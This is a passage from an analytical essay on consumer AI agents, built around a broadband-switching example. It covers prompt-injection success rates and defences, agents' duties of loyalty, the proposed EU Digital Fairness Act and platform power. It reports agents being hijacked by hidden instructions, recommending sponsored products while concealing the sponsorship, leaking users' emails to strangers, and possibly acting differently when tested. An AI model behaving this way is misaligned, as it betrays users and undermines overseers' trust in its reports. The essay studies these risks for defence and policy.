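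The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

In a 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. The measured rates are probably lower because almost every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds within a few attempts. Even so, the single-attempt rate greatly understates a persistent attacker's chance of success.

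Later models resist injection attacks better. In a Gray Swan test of agents in general, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Attack success rates in browsers have fallen even more since 2025. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic results in which attackers succeeded in 49.36% of browser scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

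Consumers may not get the strongest model, because it costs more to run. Anthropic's budget model, Haiku 5.5, came close to the company's best models in tests on coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) adds that most of its remaining weakness was in operating a screen, as the broadband agent does when a company offers no programming interface.

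Independent tests are less reassuring. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. They could see the agent's whole conversation, which made attacks easier than they would be on the web, but the count left out unconcealed attacks that a user might notice too late.

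*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs without added defences. Some of the models it tested are old, so the average is a poor guide to how the best current agents would do. The results do suggest that better models aren't automatically safer. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, compared with 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. The smaller model's rate may be lower partly because it was less able to carry out what the attacker wanted.

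### What the defences cost

Training a model to resist injections is the most convenient defence for users, who don't have to do anything. It also seems to make a large difference. In the public competition, a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did. But a model trained this way may also ignore legitimate instructions, such as the company's explanation of how to cancel. Developers can help the model distinguish between the two by marking which text comes from outside. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version of this, called spotlighting, along with the company's filters.

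Filters are separate programs that look for attacks in what the agent reads, or for signs that the agent is about to do something suspicious. Anthropic measured their effect in 2025 with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each browser environment. Without filters, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The company's older safeguards lowered this only slightly, to 7.6%, while its improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

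A filter's main drawback is false alarms. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 99% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless pages. It will flag about 100 harmless pages for each real attack. If the agent stops at every flagged page, the user will soon switch the filter off, and if it skips those pages, it may miss the €28 tariff. *BrowseSafe++* found substantial false-positive rates even among leading general-purpose models. The project's own specialised detector was more accurate overall, as well as cheaper and faster.

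A stricter approach separates planning from untrusted content. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model writes the plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the web pages, but it has no tools and can only fill in values that the plan asks for. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and blocks transfers that break the rules.

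For the broadband contract, the plan might be to collect the price, speed and term from each tariff page, discard tariffs that break a limit, and order the cheapest one left. A page with injected instructions could still contain a false price, but it could not add a step that sends the user's emails to a stranger, because the model that writes the steps never reads the page.

This protection makes the agent less flexible. An agent with the protection completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The loss is probably greater for agents that work through the screen, because each step depends on what the last page showed. If a company unexpectedly asks for the old contract number halfway through an order, a fixed plan may have no step for it.

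The user or provider can also remove one part of the dangerous combination:

| Remove | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent searches in a browser where she isn't logged in to anything | It can't see her current contract or cancel it |
| Untrusted content | The agent visits only a few approved sites | It may miss cheaper companies, and approved sites can still carry strangers' reviews |
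| A way out | The agent can read but not submit forms or send messages | She has to place the order herself |

Chaikin and Sahib similarly recommend keeping agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing and giving it as few permissions as possible.

Splitting the job into stages reduces the loss. The agent could first compare tariffs while logged out, using only a postcode. A fresh agent could then place the order, with access to the user's details and to no site except the chosen company's. The first agent should pass on only the company, tariff, price, speed and term, because its full notes could include an injection from a review page. Some companies show prices only for a full address, so the search would be a little less complete.

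Human approval works best for visible, consequential actions, such as a payment to an unfamiliar company. It does less against data theft, because the step that leaks the data may look like ordinary browsing and never trigger a request for approval. A hijacked agent could also describe its action misleadingly. Asking about every page would take up the time the agent was supposed to save, and users tend to approve requests without reading them.

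### Solved or only managed?

The optimistic view is based on models' growing resistance to prompt injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and The Decoder's headline suggested that the model may have solved the problem for browsers. If models keep getting better at judging whether text serves the user's request, successful attacks could become too rare and difficult to be worth attempting.

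OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In October 2025, Willison wrote that he remained "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole". Both statements predate Opus 5, but the main reason for them still holds. Models read instructions and data in one stream, and attackers adapt to each new defence. The security company PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in such findings, claims that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeeded against leading models from every provider.

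Test results may also overstate how well models resist these attacks. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* explains that an agent may act differently if it suspects a test. To make the tests more realistic, Chrome's engineers built thousands of imitation websites that the agent reaches at realistic addresses. The engineers still have to think of the attacks themselves.

For now, "managed" seems the better description, largely because of scale. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages a year for each user, one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and 2% of those injections succeed. Each user then has a 0.2% chance of a hijacking each year, which she might reasonably accept if the agent can't reach her savings. With ten million users, that comes to about 20,000 hijackings a year, enough to keep attackers interested. A provider can lower that number with better training and filters. To rule out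 a particular loss, such as a payment to a stranger, it also needs limits enforced by software.

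## Whose interests the agent serves

An agent can also work against its user when nobody has attacked it. If it orders the €34 contract because the agent's provider earns a commission, and leaves the €28 one out of its report, it stays within every limit the user set but is not loyal to the user. In law, a loyal representative acts for the principal's benefit and not for its own or a third party's.

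### Loyalty, obedience, competence and honesty

Loyalty is only one of the things people expect from a representative. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, take their list of duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US law on people who act for others. Courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative. Applied to the broadband contract, the main duties look like this:

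| Duty | What it requires | A breach in the broadband case |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act only for the principal and take no secret profit | The agent picks the €34 tariff because its provider earns a commission |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions | It signs a 24-month contract because the monthly price is lower |
| Care, or competence | Work as diligently as a comparable representative would | It accepts the first reply and never looks at the €28 tariff |
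| Disclosure, or honesty | Tell the principal the facts that matter | It doesn't mention that the old contract is still running |

The agent that signs for 24 months is disobedient but may well be loyal, since it acted to save the user money. The agent that accepts the first reply is loyal but careless. It costs her €72 a year, the same as the agent that follows the commission, and she can't tell from the contract which of the two she had. The difference matters because a better model would probably fix the carelessness, but it wouldn't fix the disloyalty and might make steering harder to spot.

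The Restatement also lists confidentiality, which bars a representative from revealing the principal's information or using it for other purposes without permission. The broadband user's most valuable secret is that she would pay up to €35.

### Several companies behind one agent

A human representative normally has one principal and may serve two only if both give informed consent. Even when firms and sub-agents are involved, the law treats each link as a relationship between two parties. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents don't fit this pattern because several parties shape what they do. One company trains the model. Another may run it on its servers and decide how to filter requests. A third writes the program around the model, including a "system prompt", which contains standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. The user then adds her request. She may have a contract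 with only one of these companies, and she can't inspect or change most of what the others have done.

Cheong and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that it is unclear who the principal is. A lawyer's client remains her principal even though law school, her employer and professional rules all shape how she works. Similarly, a company can influence an agent by training its model to refuse fraud, without putting its own sales ahead of the user's interests. The number of companies that influence the agent therefore matters less than whether any of them gains when the agent chooses differently, and whether the user can find out.

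An AI agent also differs from a lawyer in how it can be influenced. Somebody who wants to influence a lawyer has to persuade or bribe her, and she will know that it happened. The provider of an AI agent can change how the model makes judgements. The model may then write a favourable comparison of a €34 tariff that shows no trace of the provider's influence.

Two further conflicts arise because one provider serves many people. The provider may supply both the user's agent and the broadband company's sales agent. A human negotiator who represented both sides would need consent from each. The provider's users may also compete with each other. If a company offers 100 discounts and 300 users ask their agents to get one, each agent can be loyal to its own user, but the provider decides whose requests run first. Cheong and colleagues consider it a breach of loyalty to give lower-paying users less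 computing power without telling them.

### Where another interest can enter

| Route | Broadband example | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to describe partner companies more favourably | Nothing in a single answer |
| Hidden instructions | The system prompt tells the agent to propose a partner first | Nothing, unless the prompt leaks |
| Ranking | The agent's search tool lists partners at the top | A different order on another site |
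| Commission | The provider earns €40 when she signs | Only what the provider discloses |
| Advertising | Companies pay for a mention in the agent's report | A label, if there is one |
| Use of data | The provider tells companies that she would pay €35 | Offers that come in just under €35 |

The easiest way for a provider to favour a partner may be to change the order of the search results, because the order of offers often influenced what agents chose in the experiments described earlier. This would require no change to the model or its instructions.

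*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses Amazon as its main example. In April 2025, Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026, the company made it part of "Alexa for Shopping", which bases its recommendations on the user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon benefits when shoppers stay in its app. It also learns what they buy from competitors and sells advertising to companies whose products the agent could recommend. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives. The company therefore has a motive and an opportunity to steer shoppers, but this isn't evidence that the agent does so.

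The data an agent collects can be worth more than a commission. An agent that searches the user's email for her old contract may also find overdue bills and letters from a clinic. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it could combine these to infer financial distress, illness or immigration status, none of which she has disclosed. A provider could use these inferences for advertising long after the agent has finished the broadband task.

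Outsiders can also get an agent to cooperate without paying for it. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. One agent recognised that it should consult its owner before granting a stranger's request about her files, then went ahead anyway. A human representative who did this would usually have a motive, such as a bribe, but the agents had none, so removing commissions won't guarantee that agents act loyally.

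### Do models favour a paying company?

The most direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues (2026), whose results Cheong and colleagues summarise. Wu and colleagues tested 23 leading and older language models on commercial recommendations. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They also promoted predatory services such as payday loans when instructed to in system prompts. The models did this by leaving out information and framing the comparison in the sponsor's favour, without lying explicitly.

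The payday loan result depended on the system prompt, so it mainly shows that a company running such a model can make it act against the user's interests. It doesn't show how many companies do so. Most of the models behaved this way, but not all, which suggests that training can help.

In the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, by contrast, a "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to buy a product. The two results are compatible. The label came from a seller's page, and the models treated it as a mild reason for caution. System prompt instructions come from the company that operates the agent, and developers train models to follow them. An agent may therefore discount other companies' advertising fairly well but its own provider's badly.

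What steering costs the user depends on how much weight the agent gives to the provider's income. Suppose it chooses the contract with the lowest score, where

Score = T − w × K

T is what the user pays over the contract, K is the commission, and w is the value the agent places on a euro for the provider compared with a euro for her. A loyal agent has w = 0. At w = 1, it treats the provider's money as equal to hers. Take the €28 tariff, which pays no commission and costs €336 over 12 months, and compare it with tariffs that pay the provider €40:

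| Price of the tariff that pays €40 | Extra cost to the user over 12 months | The agent picks it if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| €29 a month | €12 | 0.3 |
| €31 a month | €36 | 0.9 |
| €34 a month | €72 | 1.8 |

An agent slightly biased towards its provider would cost her €12, which she would probably never notice. At w = 1, it would choose the €31 tariff. Across 100,000 such users, the provider would collect €4 million and the users would overpay by €3.6 million. Each user would lose €36, which would give them little reason to go to court.

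### The proposal to make providers fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. Genasci Smith and colleagues want this status for companies that develop consumer agents or offer them to the public, particularly where the stakes are high. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. A provider's interests can differ from the user's, and it can steer the agent.
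2. The user can't protect herself, even if the provider discloses the conflict.
3. Existing law leaves a gap.
4. The law already requires loyalty from people in a comparable position.
5. Companies can carry this duty although software cannot.

There is good evidence that agents can steer users, but little evidence that they do so in practice. The case against relying on disclosure is stronger, because disclosure helps only if users have the time, attention and skill to assess it, and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. Users usually don't see which offers an agent rejected, and those who let it order without their approval may see nothing until after the order is placed.

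The brief's discussion of existing law deals mainly with the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has taken action against AI companies such as DoNotPay, which exaggerated what its "AI lawyer" could do. Those cases concerned false advertising, whereas a provider can steer users without making any false claim. The FTC's guidelines on endorsements call for disclosure of connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation, but it isn't clear how the FTC will apply them to agents. It could also try to treat steering as an unfair practice, as it has done with manipulative website design. Existing law therefore leaves a gap in practice, though possibly a smaller one than the proposal suggests.

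In 2015, the legal scholar Jack Balkin compared technology companies to lawyers and doctors, and proposed treating them as "information fiduciaries" because they hold so much personal data. The idea remained largely academic, partly because a social network or search engine serves many people with conflicting interests and rarely carries out a task for one of them. An agent that replaces someone's broadband contract is carrying out a task for that person, so the comparison fits agents better than it fit those services. Cheong and colleagues cite a growing body of work that applies agency law to AI, including Riedl and Desai (2025).

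Even so, Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect courts to create the duty by themselves. An agency relationship requires the principal to control the representative directly, and the user doesn't control the provider. The software can't owe the duty either, because it has no legal personality and no assets to pay a judgment. They therefore want legislation that puts it on the companies, with at least four obligations:

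- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees or shared revenue. The provider would have to mention the €40.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests. Disclosing the €40 wouldn't excuse hiding the €28 tariff.
- Use data from the task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaches this duty even if the client loses nothing, and the same would apply to a provider that sold her €35 limit.
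- Obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas defined by law.

The duty would apply only when an agent acts within the authority its user has delegated. The model is the 1974 US law on workplace pensions, which treats a company as a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe such duties, so a broadband agent might not be covered at first.

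US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, takes a similar approach. It would create a registry of trusted agent providers and prohibit agents from acting in ways that benefit the provider but harm the user. It was still a draft in August.

### Objections to the fiduciary model

Cheong and colleagues think comparing AI agents to human representatives encourages undeserved trust in the agents. The duty of disclosure assumes that an agent can examine and report its own reasons, which models can't do reliably. There is no professional standard for judging their care. They also have no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter them.

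These are good reasons not to impose duties on software, but Genasci Smith and colleagues don't propose that. A company can turn down commissions, or keep them out of the ranking, whether or not its model understands loyalty. Users may still read "fiduciary" as a promise of competence. Suppose the duty saves a user from a €36 overcharge, but she then skips a check that would have cut the chance of a €200 error by ten percentage points. Skipping the check costs her €20 on average, which is more than half of what the duty saved her.

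An agent's loyalty is also hard to verify. A user with one contract can't do it, and the agent's own explanation of its choice is weak evidence. A regulator could detect disloyalty much more easily with paired tests, sending the same request many times and changing only which company pays the commission. If the agent chose a company 50% of the time when it paid no commission and 60% when it paid one, just under 400 requests in each condition would give the regulator about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller biases would take far more requests to detect, and the provider would have to let the regulator change the commissions in a test copy of its system. Genasci Smith and colleagues likewise don't want to rely on private lawsuits alone, because users can't see the breaches and usually lose little from each one.

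Agents loyal only to their users might also treat everyone else badly. Human representatives need not obey unlawful instructions, and they are personally liable to third parties for fraud or misrepresentation, even when they act within their authority. A law for AI agents would need equivalent limits, because an agent that can contact every broadband company in the country can easily mislead all of them.

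### A commission, a lie and a harmful instruction

#### The provider earns €40 per sign-up

The steering described above occurs when only one company pays. If every company pays the same €40, the provider has no reason to prefer one of them, but it still gains whenever the user switches. Suppose the best new tariff would save her €1 a month. A loyal agent would tell her to keep her old contract, because €12 a year is hardly worth the trouble of switching. But the provider earns €40 if she switches, and can earn it again if she switches the next year.

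The provider might instead pass the commission on to her as a rebate. The €34 tariff would then cost her €368 over the year, €32 more than the €28 tariff. A loyal agent should include the rebate in its comparison and still choose the €28 tariff.

Under the Restatement, an undisclosed commission is already a breach, even if the user gets the best contract available. The Stanford proposal would also require disclosure, and would prohibit steering that "materially" harms her. A €72 loss probably counts as material, but a €12 loss may not. Without commissions, agent providers would need another source of income, but the user might do better to pay for the agent herself, since a €2 fee is much less than an extra €36 on her broadband bill.

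#### The user asks the agent to lie

Suppose she tells the agent to lie to her old company that she is moving abroad, so that it will waive her month's notice and save her €33. A loyal agent can refuse, because loyalty doesn't require a representative to deceive others. But it should tell her that it has refused, or she will assume that the old contract has ended.

An agent can keep a secret without lying. If the new company's agent asks for her highest price, her agent should decline to answer, since her €35 limit is confidential. It shouldn't claim that she can't pay more than €28. It may say that a competitor offers €28 if that is true, which is also more useful in a negotiation. In practice, agents may struggle to follow this distinction reliably. Cheong and colleagues say that AI agents routinely fail both at following lawful instructions and at refusing unlawful ones.

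#### The instruction harms the user

She asked for a new contract within ten days. Suppose the agent discovers that her old contract, at €33 a month, can't end for another eight months. If it follows her instruction and orders the €28 tariff now, she will pay €600 over the next year for the two contracts. If she waits until the old one ends to switch, she will pay €376, which is €224 less.

A loyal agent would show her both totals before placing the order and let her choose. An agent that only follows instructions would place the order straight away, while one that decides for itself to wait eight months would exceed its authority, however good its reasons. If she still wants the new line now, perhaps because the old one keeps failing during work calls, the agent should order it.

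As the case shows, a provider could use any duty to act in the user's "best interests" to override her, or to justify pushing a product she didn't ask for. Genasci Smith and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the duty to the task she has delegated. Requiring the agent to warn her and then follow her decision would reduce it further, at least for lawful choices where any harm would fall mostly on her.

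### The European Commission's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all member states and includes rules for AI agents. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted the next day that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had yet to take positions. On 4 December, Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reported that the legislative procedure was still to come. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force and may change a good deal before then.

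#### Which agents the rules would cover

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. The broadband agent clearly meets this definition. According to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade press report, the law firm Bristows thinks the definition may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. A system is covered even if the user approves every purchase. Software that can recommend tariffs but not order them is probably not covered, although its provider could earn the same commission.

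#### Three settings and one exception

Article 26 applies to businesses that offer such systems to consumers, whether the system is an independent agent or a shop's own assistant. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of the three confirmation settings mentioned earlier, which she could change at any time. The provider would confirm her choice in a form she can keep, such as an email. But under Article 26(4)(b), if the provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation, whatever setting she chose.

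| Her setting | No payment or conflict | Payment or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every contract | The agent asks | The agent discloses the conflict and asks |
| Confirm only contracts that meet her criteria | The agent asks about those and orders the rest | The agent discloses the conflict and asks |
| Confirm nothing | The agent orders | The agent discloses the conflict and asks |

The exception still lets the agent propose the €34 tariff because of the commission, as long as it discloses the commission and asks the user. William Fry therefore overstates the protection in calling this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". Before agreeing, the user would see basic information about the proposed contract, including the price and the seller. To judge whether the conflict has cost her anything, she would also need to see the €28 tariff the agent rejected. Agency law allows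 a representative to act despite a conflict if the principal gives informed consent, and it is doubtful that consent without this comparison is informed. People also often say yes when asked, as they did in Yan's experiment.

The indirect effect could be larger. An agent funded by subscriptions could work without interrupting the user, while one funded by commissions would have to stop at each contract that earns it money. This would give providers a reason to give up commissions if users value agents that don't interrupt them. Few users seem to at the moment, judging by the surveys described earlier.

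#### Commissions on completed sales

The provider earns the €40 only if the user signs the contract, not merely for proposing it. CIOtrends reports that Bristows regards it as an open question whether such a commission counts as payment "for proposing" a contract. William Fry assumes that commissions and affiliate fees are covered.

The broader reading makes more sense. A provider that earns €40 if the user chooses one company, and nothing if she chooses another, has a clear conflict of interest, so the €40 should count under the other half of the rule even if it isn't a payment for the proposal. Otherwise, providers could avoid the rule by replacing fees for recommendations with fees for completed sales. The Parliament and the Council could settle this by naming commissions in the text.

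Shops that run their own assistants face a similar uncertainty. A broadband company gains when its assistant proposes the company's own tariff. If that counts as a conflict of interest, the assistant could never place an order without confirmation, whatever the customer had chosen. According to William Fry, the recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) appear to support this reading. CIOtrends reports that Bristows considers the question unresolved. Customers know whose assistant they are using, so a strict rule would protect them less here than with an agent that claims to be independent.

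#### Financial services and automated sellers

Article 26 excludes financial services, so the rule on conflicts of interest would not cover an agent that picks a mortgage or a loan, even though a bad choice can easily cost thousands of euros. The Stanford proposal would cover finance from the start. Other EU rules apply to financial services, but they make up for the exclusion only if they also cover agents that earn money from the products they choose.

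Article 27 covers contracts in which both sides use automated systems, for example when the user's agent orders from the broadband company's sales agent. The seller could supply the legally required information in machine-readable form, and some formalities would disappear, including the button that tells the customer her order obliges her to pay. She would receive a readable confirmation afterwards. If she lets the agent order without her approval, she might first learn of a 24-month term from that confirmation, so she would depend even more on the agent to read the terms carefully and in her interest.

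The proposal also barely addresses sellers who try to influence the agent. Its ban on manipulative design applies to interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. William Fry notes that it doesn't mention instructions hidden on a product page for an agent to read. The general rules may cover such instructions, depending on whether the agent's decision counts as the consumer's.

#### Checking compliance

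Breaking the rules on agents would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. A companion proposal would let the Commission itself investigate large companies. According to National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package*, its powers would include test purchases, on-site inspections at which a company has to explain its algorithms, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Investigators could use these powers to run something close to the paired tests above. But the Commission could act only on infringements that harm, or are likely to harm, consumers in at least two thirds of member states that together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. The national authority would handle a broadband agent that steers customers in a single country.

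In the UK, regulators have so far relied on existing consumer law and guidance. According to Lewis Silkin, they have issued a joint statement asking businesses to think about how they disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations. The statement has no equivalent of Article 26's compulsory confirmation, so a British user who had switched off confirmations might learn about the €40 only after the agent had signed.

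## Whether agents strengthen or weaken dominant platforms

A user who finds out that her agent chose the €34 tariff to earn a commission can complain to a regulator or switch to another agent. If switching is easy, agent providers have a reason to treat users well even where the law is weak. People disagree about whether agents will make it easier or harder for users to leave the online companies they depend on.

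One prediction is that agents will weaken the dominant platforms. Many shoppers start at Amazon or Google because checking twenty websites is tedious. An agent can check all twenty, enter a shopper's details at a new shop and close their old account, so inconvenience no longer keeps them on the same platform.

The opposite prediction is that one agent will take over the choices people now make on those twenty websites. The company that controls the agent would then decide which offers people see. The agent would also store each user's habits, budget and past complaints from all of those sites, so leaving it would be harder than leaving any single website.

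Both predictions could come true, because they can apply to different companies. An agent may make it easier for the broadband user to switch broadband companies, but she may find it harder to switch agents. Amazon could lose power over shoppers to the company that provides their agent.

### Why platform agents may be the default

Kapoor and colleagues defend the second prediction, although they think policy can still change the outcome. Their argument has roughly four steps:

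1. Companies that run platforms, or want to, are best placed to build widely used agents.
2. These companies make money by shaping how users and sellers deal with each other.
3. An agent knows more about its user than a website does and can act for her, so it can shape those dealings more strongly.
4. By default, successful agents will therefore increase platform power.

The first step rests mainly on what platform companies already have. They have billions of users, records of how people work that are useful for training agents, and large AI investments that need to earn a return. They can also buy small competitors or undercut them. Even a successful challenger might not change the pattern. Kapoor and colleagues expect companies such as OpenAI and xAI to try to become platforms themselves.

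The first of the four harms they describe is more effective surveillance. Advertisers today rely on statistics about millions of people, and each person ignores most of the ads she sees. An agent that has read a user's email could know that her connection failed during a work call yesterday and recommend an expensive internet plan today.

Market design is a second source of platform power. A guest who liked an Airbnb flat can arrange the next stay directly with its owner, and a careful shopper can do her own research. People who leave such tasks to an agent have fewer chances to bypass the platform, so its provider can steer them more easily.

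Agents could also control what people pay attention to. Someone who reads several news sites comes across different views, whereas an agent that summarises the news for her chooses both the stories and the wording. It could gradually change her tastes by approving of some choices and not others.

The fourth harm is that platforms would govern their users more closely. A social network usually removes a post after someone publishes it, but an agent's provider can block an action before the agent takes it, even if the provider's rule is unfair.

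Market design is the best supported of the four, because models in the experiments described earlier favoured sponsors when instructed to in their system prompts. The other three are plausible extensions of what platforms do now, but the paper reports no measurements of them in agents. The second step also fits companies that earn money from advertising and commissions better than those that rely on subscriptions.

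### What agent advocates would change

An agent advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, so its maker couldn't watch what she does. It could read a social network for her and pass on the posts without the advertising and tracking. It could combine several networks into one feed, or run a group chat for friends who use different messaging apps. This would weaken network effects, which keep people on a platform because their friends are there.

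Advocates would still need some service to match buyers with sellers, but they could monitor it for unfair treatment and switch to another if they found it. They could also organise users, for example by having a thousand broadband customers threaten to leave their provider together, which almost nobody would bother to arrange themselves.

The obvious difficulty is that advertising pays for many free services. If advocates remove the advertising, a social network loses income each time someone uses one, and has a good reason to block them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose several measures to help advocates:

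| Measure | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Let small companies build agents without a competitor's permission | The companies that release the best open models can stop doing so |
| Public computing power | Make advocates affordable when they are too demanding for a home computer | Taxpayers would have to fund it |
| Shared protocols | Let agents from different makers deal with each other | Companies can add features that work only between their own agents |
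| Competition rules | Stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps make them offer programming interfaces | Services also have legitimate reasons to refuse some agents |
| Data portability | Let users take their data to another agent | The new agent has to be able to use it |
| Credentials | Show an agent's abilities and who answers for it | Small makers may struggle to obtain them |
| Clearinghouses | Check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion, and provide redress | They could become powerful themselves |

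Meta's recent history supports the worry about open models. The company was a leader in open AI when Kapoor and colleagues wrote, but Fortune (2026) reported that it launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 for use mainly inside its own products. By October it also had a version, Muse Spark Open, that developers can run on an Apple desktop computer without cloud services, according to an Israeli press report, Globes' *מטא מכה את התחזיות* (2026). This version makes locally run agents look closer than the paper suggested, but its release also shows how quickly one company's policy can change.

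### Objections to the argument

Kapoor and colleagues consider the possibility that platform agents will never become reliable or cheap enough to matter. This looks less likely now that millions of people have signed up for one, even though agents still fail at most long tasks.

Shops and other services might also block platform agents. Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks after its launch, according to Gadget Flow's *First impressions*. Amazon has also sued Perplexity over its agent. But obstruction probably harms advocates more than platform agents, because Meta can offer a retailer a very large audience in return for cooperation, while a small company with 50,000 users has little to offer.

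Another objection is that people may prefer platform agents, which come with familiar accounts, good engineering and a free tier. Kapoor and colleagues reply that only some of the risks they describe would be enough to justify promoting advocates. This reply supports cheap measures such as data portability, which still let people choose a platform agent, but it is a much weaker case for spending billions on public models that few people might use.

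Advocates may also fail to serve their users' interests, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model will. None of the proposed measures solves this problem, but platform agents have it too. An advocate that earns no commission at least avoids one source of bad choices.

Earlier attempts to build decentralised alternatives to platforms mostly failed. Kapoor and colleagues argue that agents can escape network effects, which seems broadly right. An agent can compare tariffs for its first user, whereas a new social network is of little use until the user's friends join. The agent keeps this advantage only while websites allow it access.

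#### Would the makers of advocates behave any better?

A company that makes advocates also needs income, and it could turn its product into a platform agent once it has enough users. Kapoor and colleagues raise this problem but don't really answer it. They point to their proposed measures and note that user-centric companies can build advocates without waiting for anyone else, but that doesn't explain why those companies would stay user-centric.

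The temptation to take commissions depends on how the agent's maker already earns money. Suppose a million users each change one contract a year and pay a €2 fee, so the maker earns €2 million. Also taking a €40 commission on each change would raise this to as much as €42 million. Ignoring costs, the maker would earn more than before unless over about 95% of users left. If each user instead paid €20 a month, the maker would already earn €240 million a year, and commissions would add at most €40 million. It would then earn less than before if more than about 14% of users left.

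Open code makes it easier for users to leave, because a competitor can copy the agent and continue the original version. But the first example shows that an easy exit may not be enough to keep a maker loyal when its users pay very little. Such a maker would also need a legal duty or an owner that doesn't seek profit.

#### Would clearinghouses become the new platforms?

Kapoor and colleagues think a clearinghouse would not become a dominant platform, because platforms bundle many functions and a clearinghouse would have one narrow role. This is only partly convincing, because they expect clearinghouses to have several functions: detecting fraud and collusion, stopping agents from manipulating each other, providing redress and possibly refusing agents without credentials. A clearinghouse also becomes more useful as more agents join it, which favours one large operator.

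They compare a clearinghouse to the infrastructure for online payments. Card networks do a fairly narrow job, yet merchants have complained for years about their fees and have little choice but to accept them. A dominant clearinghouse could similarly charge high fees or exclude small agents. But it wouldn't rank tariffs, so it would have much less influence than a platform agent over which contract the user signs. Having several clearinghouses that accept each other's transactions would reduce the remaining risk.

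#### Harms that advocates would leave in place

Criminals can misuse advocates, agents can collude, and software can replace people's jobs whoever controls it. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and reply that advocates address only the harms of platform agents. Advocates could do more good than harm, but the paper goes too far in calling them a "pareto improvement" on the default path, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. Platforms would lose revenue, people who rely on free services might lose them, and a fraudster might find an agent without a platform's controls more useful.

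### Muse as a test case

Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September 2026 and in the UK on 24 November, after talks with two British regulators. Muse closely matches the platform agent that the paper predicted. Meta (2026) reports that 3.64 billion people used its apps each day in September. People can use Muse in one of those apps, WhatsApp.

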